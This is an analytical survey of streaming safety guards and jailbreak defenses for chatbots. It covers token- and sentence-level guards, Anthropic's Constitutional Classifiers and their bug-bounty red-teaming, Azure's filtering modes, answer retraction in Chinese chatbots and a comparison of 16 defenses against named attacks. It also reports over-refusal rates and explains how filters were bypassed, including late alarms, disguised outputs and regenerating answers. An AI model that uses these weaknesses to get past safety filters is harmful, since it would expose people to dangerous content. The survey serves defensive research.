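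The largest SCM had an F1 of 97.2% for harmful responses in FineHarm, but it scored lower on other data. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) measured 83.4% on BeaverTails, 80.4% on Aegis 2.0 and 59.8% on SafeRLHF, three public collections of labeled responses. Part of the drop may reflect different definitions of harm, since other guards also scored poorly on SafeRLHF in that study.

### How false alarms add up

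A guard that judges every token has many chances to make a mistake. If it raises a false alarm on each harmless token with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000, a guard that stops at the first alarm interrupts 4.9% of harmless 500-token answers. The table shows how other stopping rules would change this rate, assuming 20-token sentences and the same error rate for each check.

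| Rule for stopping | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| Two alarms anywhere | 0.12% | 1.8% |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.0005% | 0.002% |
| One alarm, one check per sentence | 0.25% | 1.0% |

Requiring two alarms in a row delays the stop by only one token. Checking whole sentences can delay it by the length of a sentence, but gives the guard more context for each decision.

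SCM counts alarms over the whole response, so its false alarms still accumulate with length. If each harmless token had an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, stopping at the fourth alarm would cut off about 2% of harmless 100-token answers but 74% of harmless 500-token answers. The harmless responses in FineHarm are about half as long as the harmful ones, so the test may understate this problem for long, harmless answers. A higher limit stops fewer harmless responses but misses more harmful ones. When Li and colleagues raised the limit, $k$, from 1 to 10, precision for harmful responses rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

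A rule that needs many alarms also cannot stop a harmful answer that is only a few tokens long. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) therefore stops a response if one token has a harm probability of at least 97.5%, or if two consecutive tokens reach 70%.

It is optimistic to assume that false alarms at different tokens are independent. A guard that misclassifies a question about overdose prevention as a request for harmful advice will probably make the same error at many neighboring tokens, so a second alarm soon follows the first. Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen Team, requires two alarms in a row, but *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) found that the guard's largest version still flagged 4.6% of harmless responses to XSTest prompts.

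### Do guards stop too early?

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one family of guards for complete text and another for streaming. The streaming guards have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion weights and support up to 119 languages. They classify each token as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether to treat controversial text as unsafe.

To label the training data, the Qwen Team sampled continuations from every point in a harmful response and had the whole-response guard judge them. The "unsafe" label starts at the first point where most continuations are unsafe, if a language model confirms it. The team calls the loss of accuracy from streaming modest. In figures that Kavumba and colleagues collected from six benchmarks, the 8B streaming guard had an average F1 of 80.4%, compared with 83.6% for the whole-response version.

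Fang and colleagues argue that training on token labels makes guards react to isolated keywords. They had people mark the first explicitly harmful token in 300 responses and compared its position with the point where each guard intervened. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B and SCM tended to stop responses before the marked token. The paper reports this as distributions over response length and gives no average number of tokens.

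This result shows that the guards act early, but it doesn't show that they act wrongly, because every response in the test did become harmful. The guards may have reacted to keywords, or they may have correctly predicted that the response would become harmful.

NExT-Guard, the alternative that Fang and colleagues propose, needs no token labels. It starts from a guard for complete responses and breaks its hidden states into many separate features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each state as a combination of a few features. For each feature $j$, it compares the activations on safe and unsafe examples:

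$$s_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. NExT-Guard typically selects the 32 features with the highest scores, adds up their activations at each token, weighted by $s_j$, and stops the response if the sum exceeds a threshold. In the test with human labels, its interventions followed the marked tokens more closely. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free because it can use published autoencoders, although their experimental setup describes training one on the guard.

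NExT-Guard's average F1 on three response benchmarks was 84.3%, compared with 77.0% for the best other streaming guard, the 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The whole advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and the Qwen guard 63.7%. The Qwen guard was ahead on BeaverTails, 84.6% to 81.2%, and the two were almost equal on Aegis 2.0.

HaloGuard provides stronger evidence that a guard can stop early for the wrong reason. Lenin and colleagues tested their guard on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, which a guard can tell apart only by reading the response. The first version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could get most answers right by judging the prompt alone.

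The researchers then added 106,043 responses written to correct the guard's mistakes. About half of the unsafe ones start harmlessly and turn harmful later. The developers report that averaging the weights of the original and corrected guards raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced false positives by 38%.

SCM cannot be relying on the prompt alone. FineHarm includes 6,091 harmless responses to harmful prompts, and a guard that judged only the prompt would classify about 79% of the dataset correctly, far below SCM's score. But many of these harmless responses are probably refusals, which a guard can recognize from their first words. Only 160 harmful responses answer a harmless prompt, so FineHarm offers little training on answers that turn harmful unexpectedly.

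### Predicting the continuation

Kavumba and colleagues defend early action. Their guard, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be, so it can stop a response before any explicit harm appears. To get a training target for an unfinished response, they had four models write four continuations each and averaged the harm scores:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\|\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

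Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the response so far, $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is one of the continuations, and $O$ is the score from a Qwen3Guard model that reads the complete text. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. An opening such as "I" or "The" gets a low target when most of its continuations are harmless, even if the actual response is harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers instead train on unfinished responses, each labeled according to the complete response.

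The main timing test uses 813 unsafe responses in which the Qwen Team marked the sentence where harm begins. A stop counts as on time if it comes before that sentence ends. The last column comes from a separate test on harmless responses to XSTest prompts.

| Guard, 8B | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
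| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard caught more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream without flagging more harmless ones. The same was true of the smallest versions, but the 3B StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of harmless responses, compared with 4.9% for the 4B Qwen3Guard-Stream. On six general benchmarks, the 8B StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9%, compared with 80.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

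The timing test cannot settle the dispute with Fang and colleagues because it does not penalize stopping too early. A guard that stopped every response at the second token would always count as on time. The XSTest result is more informative because it suggests that a guard can intervene earlier without causing more false alarms.

This approach still unavoidably cuts off some harmless answers. If 60% of the possible continuations of an opening are harmful, a guard that always stops there will cut off a harmless answer 40% of the time. One variant of StreamGuard used the most harmful continuation as its target instead of the average. It stopped 95.1% of harmful responses on time, but also flagged 6.8% of the harmless XSTest responses.

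The prediction also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8% of cases with Llama 3 8B alone, but in only 85.9% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. The model that an operator wants to protect may continue the same opening differently from all four. The Qwen Team also used sampled continuations to make the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, so the two methods are more similar than they look. The main difference is that the Qwen Team turned the continuations into a fixed boundary, while StreamGuard learns a graded risk.

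### Checking one sentence at a time

SentGuard checks the response after each complete sentence. The system holds the main model's tokens in a hidden buffer and shows the user a sentence only after the guard has approved the response up to that point. While the guard checks a sentence, the main model writes the next one. If the guard works correctly, the user never sees a harmful sentence.

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the guard on StreamSafe, their collection of 62,000 complete and partial conversations labeled for eight categories of harm. The responses include the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Training on unfinished responses raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest, a public benchmark.

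The table compares SentGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B. A false alarm means that the guard flagged a safe response at any point.

| Benchmark | Caught within two sentences: SentGuard | Caught within two sentences: Qwen | False alarms: SentGuard | False alarms: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
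| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% | 12.6% |
| Average | 90.5% | 69.6% | 7.4% | 9.3% |

SentGuard caught harm sooner on every benchmark, with similar or fewer false alarms on most. It has an advantage on StreamSafe because it was trained on data from the same collection. The main measure also counts sentences from the start of the response rather than from the start of the harm, so stopping earlier improves the score even if no harmful text has appeared yet. Even with sentence-level checks, SentGuard interrupted about one in seven of the safe responses in Safe-RLHF.

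A guard adds little delay if it runs in parallel with the main model. Yu and colleagues simulated an average response of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces of about ten tokens. Each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the main model for every check would add 576 milliseconds, whereas parallel checking added only the 36 milliseconds of the final check at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the main model sometimes had to wait for the guard, and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the first piece to be generated, which takes a quarter of a second at 40 tokens per second, and then checked.

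Token-level guards can also be fast. StreamGuard needed 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while a main model that writes 40 tokens per second takes 25 milliseconds per token. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that can report its scores only once every few tokens to save computation.

### Reasoning before stopping

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the token-level guard but adds a second check after an alarm. The guard is the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, and the second check uses the same model with added LoRA weights that let it reason in text. This second version predicts a summary of the continuation, then judges whether the whole response would be harmful. The system stops the response only if both versions classify it as unsafe. For example, an answer about preventing an overdose can continue after the word "overdose" triggers an alarm.

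Wang and colleagues tested FreoStream with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as the main models. They used four kinds of jailbreak based on AdvBench requests, four sets of harmless but sensitive requests, and GPT-5 as the judge.

| Guard | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: over-refusal | DeepSeek-R1: attack success | DeepSeek-R1: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% | 8.6% | 19.4% |
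| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 24.0% | 11.4% | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| FreoStream without reasoning | 12.0% | 28.7% | 6.5% | 20.9% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 9.4% |

Reasoning cut over-refusal with GPT-4o by three quarters and barely changed the attack success rate. Because reasoning can only cancel alarms, the lower attack success rate must come from further training of the token-level guard. The exact advantage over the 8B guard is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper lists that guard with an attack success rate of 17.9% and an over-refusal rate of 16.7%, which match neither main model's results.

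Wang and colleagues attribute the better detection to a method that extracts safety information from the reasoning examples. Let $g_s$ be the gradient, or direction of weight change, that improves token-level detection, and $g_r$ the gradient from the reasoning examples. The method keeps only the part of $g_r$ that lies along $g_s$ and adds it to $g_s$. With the paper's settings, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

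$$g_s + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s = \left(1 + \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\right) g_s$$

The result is a multiple of $g_s$, so the reasoning examples change the size of each step but not its direction. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that the small guard received more training on responses to jailbreak prompts, with token labels from the 8B guard.

FreoStream's reasoning runs in parallel with generation and can take up to 1,024 tokens. Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of the original small guard. But the main model keeps generating text while the second verdict is pending, so an operator has to hold back the new text or risk showing the user more of a harmful answer.

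## How deployed chatbots halt and withdraw answers

An operator using a streaming guard can either hold text back until the guard has checked it, which delays every answer, or show text immediately and sometimes withdraw it.

Suppose a chatbot generates 50 tokens per second and checks them in blocks of 50. The model takes one second to fill the first block, so the buffer delays the first words by that second plus the time for the check. The delay doesn't grow with the length of the answer, as long as the model writes the next block during the check.

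A smaller buffer shortens the wait but gives the guard less text to judge, so the guard may approve the first half of a dangerous instruction when the words that reveal the danger come in the next block. Without a buffer, the user sees another 50 tokens, or about 38 words, for every second the guard takes to flag harmful text.

### Buffered and asynchronous filtering

Microsoft offers both options on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's developer guide *Content streaming*, the default mode buffers text, filters it and releases it in chunks. In the asynchronous mode, text arrives token by token while the filters run. If a filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees to signal the violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at 50 tokens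 per second.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for regulated industries and for applications that cannot remove text after displaying it. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing, and leaves developers to remove text that users have already seen. In one of its examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application receives the start of the song before the copyright filter ends the stream. Microsoft warns that its copyright commitment to customers may not cover material that a filter flags late.

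Developers have a reason to choose the weaker protection, because it streams faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, lists slow streaming "in big chunks" as a known problem on Azure. The page's solution, which comes from users, is to switch to the asynchronous filter.

### How Constitutional Classifiers score an unfinished answer

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of a streaming filter built for a commercial chatbot. It describes one classifier that checks the prompt and another that checks the response as the model generates it. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping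 someone acquire restricted ones.

A language model without safety training writes prompts and responses for each item on the list. Other programs translate and paraphrase them and add known jailbreak techniques. The classifiers are language models fine-tuned on this data, so the operator can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new examples.

The output classifier gives a score at every token, which estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the stream. Training minimizes

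$$L = \lambda L_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the complete response is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the response up to token $T'$. The binary cross-entropy, BCE, grows as the prediction moves away from $y$. The term $L_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers include to keep training from distorting the model too much.

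The prediction $p$ at each token starts as that token's own score and gradually changes, over the first three quarters of training, to the highest score so far. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the highest so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. If the response is harmless, the classifier is therefore penalized for the 0.8 at every later token too. This matches actual use, where a single alarm ends the answer. Sharma and colleagues found that using the highest score from the start could make training unstable, because only one token's score then receives a correction.

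### Thousands of hours of attacks on a prototype

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 183 actively took part. They knew the system's design and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

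A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it received at least half that model's average score.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions at half the detail of the unprotected model, although nine answered more than six. When an answer had to match the model's full detail, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the listed facts.

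One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had raised an alarm. At 50 tokens per second, that is less than three seconds of text. Microsoft's asynchronous mode may let through 1,000 characters, about twice as much text. A late alarm can therefore defeat an otherwise accurate filter when the output is detailed technical instructions.

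The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The test shows that a very strict filter is hard to bypass, but it provides little evidence about a filter that users would tolerate.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure how much each part of the system helped. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on a model with it. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The rates were low even without a defense because participants had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, often losing the original meaning. Most of the protection in this test came from checking the prompt before the model began to answer.

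The researchers then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to block only chemical weapons information. It cut the success rate of attack types left out of the training data from 86% to below 5%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. Computation rose by 23.7%. Chemistry questions were wrongly refused more often than average. With the broader list of forbidden content from the bounty program, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

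### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first retested the older design against jailbreaks, using a version that refused far less often than the prototype. This time, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight test questions at half the detail or more, after 27 hours of work on average. The output classifier checked responses without the prompt, so it missed those that looked harmless on their own.

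Such disguises also reduce the quality of the model's answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse instructions, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that there are disguises that reduce quality less.

The researchers made three changes:

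- **An exchange classifier** reads the response together with the prompt. It replaced the two separate classifiers and needed about 50% more computation.
- **A cascade** runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and the expensive one only on suspicious exchanges. A false alarm at the first stage costs some computation but doesn't interrupt the user.
- **A linear probe** serves as the cheap first stage in the final system. It computes a weighted sum of the internal activations that the chatbot produces anyway, so it adds almost no work.

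Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. Its first stage checks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

The probe needed a different training loss because of harmless openings. If two responses begin identically and only one turns harmful, the earlier loss pulls the prediction for their shared opening toward 50%. The new loss averages the probe's logits over 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weights the error at each position by

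$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The researchers set $\tau = 1$. If the opening of a harmful response has a logit of −4 and the ending has a logit of 4, the ending counts about 3,000 times as much as the opening, so training hardly penalizes the probe for treating the opening as harmless. But if the probe confidently flags part of a harmless response, that error gets most of the weight.

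In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the verdict combines both scores. On stored attacks, the combination worked better than either alone because the two made different mistakes.

The table compares the versions and gives computation relative to the older design. A high-risk jailbreak answered more than five of the eight questions at half the detail.

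| System | Computation | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is the clearest result, while the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The bounty terms and the protected models also changed between tests.

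Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The older design's rate of 0.073%, also in the table, is a closer comparison and shows a much smaller improvement. The final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty program found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. So even if no participant in a bounty program finds a universal jailbreak, a better-equipped attacker might.

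In their tests on stored attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the response. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate. An alarm near the end of a recipe would count as a success for the defense, even though a user watching the stream would already have most of the recipe.

A buffer would close that gap, but with so few alarms, nearly all the conversations it delayed would be harmless. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a one-second buffer delays about 2,000 answers for each one the classifier stops.

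### What follows an alarm

When a classifier stops Claude partway through an answer, the developer's application receives the text so far and a "refusal" code. As of September 2025, Anthropic did not include a message for the user, so developers had to write their own. They also have to remove or rephrase the flagged part of the conversation. Otherwise, Claude will keep refusing, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*.

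In October 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers who often met refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 switch to the older Sonnet 4. By 2026, developers could have the system send refused requests to another model automatically, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. Anthropic includes these classifiers in Claude Fable 5 but not in Claude Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's own apps, the switch is on by default. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for two models:

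| What the classifier flags | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology that could serve good or harmful ends | No handover | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on building advanced language models | No handover | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The app tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The less capable model stays selected until the user changes it back. If the user has turned the feature off, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious.

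False alarms do less harm when the system hands a flagged request to a second model instead of refusing it. A security researcher with a legitimate question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so the operator can set a more sensitive threshold. The protection then depends on the second model being less dangerous, either because it knows less or because its own safeguards catch the request.

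The application's settings determine what happens to the partial answer. If no second model takes over, Anthropic tells developers to discard it. If one does and the application streams its output, the text stays and the second model continues from it. The partial answer then acts like a prefill, which could make the second model more likely to continue with harmful text. If the application doesn't stream, the second model doesn't receive the partial answer and starts from the beginning.

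Anthropic also charges for some refusals that come before any output, including those for biology, to make large-scale attempts to bypass the classifiers more expensive. It does this only in categories where it measures few false alarms. The refusal names the policy area involved, which helps an honest developer understand the problem but also lets an attacker see which classifier to work on.

Two of the categories protect Anthropic's business more directly than they protect the public. Its commercial terms restrict using Claude to develop competing models, and a record of Claude's reasoning could help someone train one. A low refusal rate or a high block rate is therefore a poor measure of safety unless the operator reports it by category.

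### Answers that disappear

Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek's chatbot would start showing users an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and suggest another topic. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a Reddit user's screen recording of the same behavior. In August, MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) reported a similar deletion after a question about a recent protest in China. MRC is a partisan US group, but its account matches the earlier reports.

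These deletions were meant to censor political content, not to prevent harm. Chinese rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values". A filter for weapons instructions can use the same retraction mechanism, so the Chinese services provide evidence about how well retraction works, but not about how accurately a filter recognizes dangerous content.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues made the most systematic measurements in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). In March 2025, they asked five chatbots 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each test five times. They recorded both what the browser displayed and what the service sent to the user's computer.

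The table shows how many of the 240 versions of the questions each service blocked at least once, at any stage.

| Service | Versions blocked |
|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 |
| Kimi | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 88 |
| Qwen | 62 |
| Doubao | 14 |

All five services blocked some questions before answering and cut off or removed answers to others. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes showed text briefly and then replaced it with an error message. Baidu-Chat finished the answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

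The removed text had usually already reached the user's computer. The answers DeepSeek and Qwen sent before a block were on average nearly as long as complete ones, and Baidu-Chat always sent the whole answer. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen who leads China, their computer received a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat also blocked some questions after running a web search and sending the list of links.

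An operator can prevent this leak by holding the text on its own servers until the check is complete. Deleting text in the browser only removes it from the display, and before that happens a user can read the first sentences, take a screenshot or record the screen, as the Reddit user and MRC did. Quick deletion shortens the exposure for someone who did not want to see a violent or abusive passage, but it may come too late to keep dangerous instructions from someone looking for them.

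Retracting an answer also reveals much more to a user than refusing at the start. A user who sees an answer disappear knows that the model generated it instead of refusing, that a separate filter blocked it, and roughly which words came just before the filter triggered.

Users can also get around some blocks by asking again. In tests by Ablove and colleagues, four of the five services repeated their blocks on questions in all five runs, but blocks on answers recurred every time for only about one in 12 of the affected questions. The chatbot words its answer differently on each attempt, and some versions don't contain whatever sets off the filter.

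## What the defenses cost in refusals, quality and speed

Most of the costs given so far come from developers who tested their own defenses, each with different models, prompts and judges. Mia, Wu and colleagues ran 16 defenses under the same conditions for their September 2026 survey, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*.

### A common test of 16 defenses

The researchers built an agent, a system in which a language model can call tools and use stored memories before it answers. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools, and either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answer.

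For the jailbreak test, they applied nine attacks to 50 AdvBench requests, and Llama generated the answers. Four of the attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception. Of the other five, TAP searches a branching tree of prompt revisions, Cipher and CodeChameleon encode the request, ICA adds examples of harmful answers, and Jailbroken uses handwritten techniques. An attack succeeded if the answer gave meaningful help, such as instructions or code. GPT-5-mini judged success, and the researchers also checked by hand.

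They measured over-refusal, including partial refusals, on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. GPT-5-mini scored the answers for quality, including relevance, clarity and completeness. Refusals lower this score. The table gives the results for Llama, with the average time per XSTest request. Self-Reminder adds a safety instruction to the prompt, Self-Eval has the model assess its own answer, Paraphrase rewords the prompt, and Prompt Guard filters prompts.

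| Defense | Attack success, nine attacks | Over-refusal | Response quality | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 67.9% | 13.6 s |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 67.3% | 14.6 s |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 56.8% | 59.3 s |
| Erase-and-check | 21.1% | 46.8% | 47.8% | 19.2 s |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 65.9% | 15.5 s |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 69.1% | 14.7 s |
| Self-Eval | 17.8% | 5.2% | 66.8% | 14.4 s |
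| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 35.7% | 41.5 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 14.2 s |

SafeDecoding, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check each stopped fewer than half of the jailbreaks that worked on the undefended model. SafeDecoding had almost no side effects, while erase-and-check refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. SafeProbing struck the best balance between stopping jailbreaks and avoiding side effects. Its results are more credible because they resemble those in its paper for other models.

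Prompt Guard stopped every attack by refusing everything. Its threshold may simply have been wrong, but Mia and colleagues do not report the defenses' settings.

Small differences in the table mean little. The model refused 16 harmless prompts with SafeDecoding and 20 without a defense, which is no evidence that SafeDecoding reduces over-refusal. With SmoothLLM, it refused only five more than without a defense, but its quality score fell by 11 points, so most of that loss must come from worse answers. This is expected, because SmoothLLM has the model answer a garbled prompt.

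The total times understate the slowdown because they include about 8.6 seconds for choosing a tool, with or without a defense. The final answer alone took 4.3 seconds without a defense, 5.4 with SafeDecoding, 6.5 with SafeProbing and 49.7 with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM took almost 12 times as long as no defense, roughly what ten copies of the prompt would need if the model answered them one after another. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait.

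### Gains over the model's own refusals

The average attack success rate hides large differences between the attacks.

| Attack | No defense | SafeDecoding | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76% | 28% | 48% | 46% | 12% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 40% | 60% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 42% | 44% | 6% | 32% | 2% |
| TAP | 40% | 24% | 26% | 44% | 18% |
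| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 22% | 16% | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 2% |
| ICA | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

GCG never succeeded against the undefended Llama, so no defense could lower its success rate. The 0% success rate for GCG under SafeDecoding therefore reflects Llama's own training and isn't evidence that the defense works. The higher rates for PAIR and TAP under erase-and-check are probably due to chance, since each attack was tested on only 50 requests.

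Llama's own refusals were much stronger against undisguised requests than against jailbreaks. Without a defense, only 2.5% of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts succeeded, compared with 34% of the jailbreaks. In Mia and colleagues' overall ranking, which gives equal weight to security, answer quality and efficiency, the undefended agent came second with Llama and third with Qwen. But the security score uses XSTest, where few harmful prompts succeed even without a defense, so the ranking is almost no evidence of how well a defense protects against jailbreaks.

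### A reasoning model pays differently

The results for Qwen3.5-4B cover only XSTest, so the attack column in this table refers to undisguised harmful prompts.

| Defense on Qwen | Attack success | Over-refusal | Response quality | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 2.4% | 67.3% | 72 s |
| SafeDecoding | 4.2% | 15.6% | 40.5% | 32 s |
| SmoothLLM | 11.5% | 10.0% | 45.5% | 825 s |
| Erase-and-check | 2.6% | 2.8% | 65.9% | 86 s |
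| SafeProbing | 1.0% | 7.6% | 60.6% | 141 s |
| Self-Reminder | 1.0% | 4.8% | 74.4% | 67 s |

SafeDecoding more than halved the response time, but only because Qwen almost stopped reasoning. The model wrote about 1,020 tokens of reasoning per request without the defense and 11 with it. SafeDecoding chooses the first two tokens, and its expert may have learned to start with a refusal instead of reasoning. If so, the method would need to start elsewhere on reasoning models, such as at the first token after the reasoning.

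SmoothLLM took almost 14 minutes per request because the model can produce a long chain of reasoning for every altered copy. It also made undisguised attacks more successful on both models, perhaps because random typos obscured the words that would normally lead to a refusal.

The same defense can wrongly refuse far more harmless prompts on one model than on another, so an operator cannot rely on a refusal rate published for a different model. Erase-and-check wrongly refused 46.8% of harmless prompts with Llama and 2.8% with Qwen, while Self-Reminder refused 22.0% with Llama and 4.8% with Qwen.

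### Why the results differ from the original papers

SafeDecoding cut DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 0% in its original test, but had no effect on the attack in this test. The new mix of attacks does not explain the weaker results, since SafeDecoding helped less against the four attacks used in both tests (GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and DeepInception) than against the other five. The average success rate fell from 35% to 22% for those four and from 33% to 14% for the others.

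The model is a more likely reason. Llama 3.1 already refuses many of the attacks that work on Vicuna, and its safety training handles the remaining ones badly. SafeDecoding's expert, a tuned copy of the same model, may share these weaknesses.

The results also depend on the judge. The original test checked for refusal phrases, while GPT-5-mini checked for usable help. Even two language models used as judges may disagree. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent XSTest's harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and classified the answers with GPT-4o-mini. The undefended model accepted 7.5% of the prompts, three times the rate that Mia and colleagues measured, although the agent setup may account for part of the gap.

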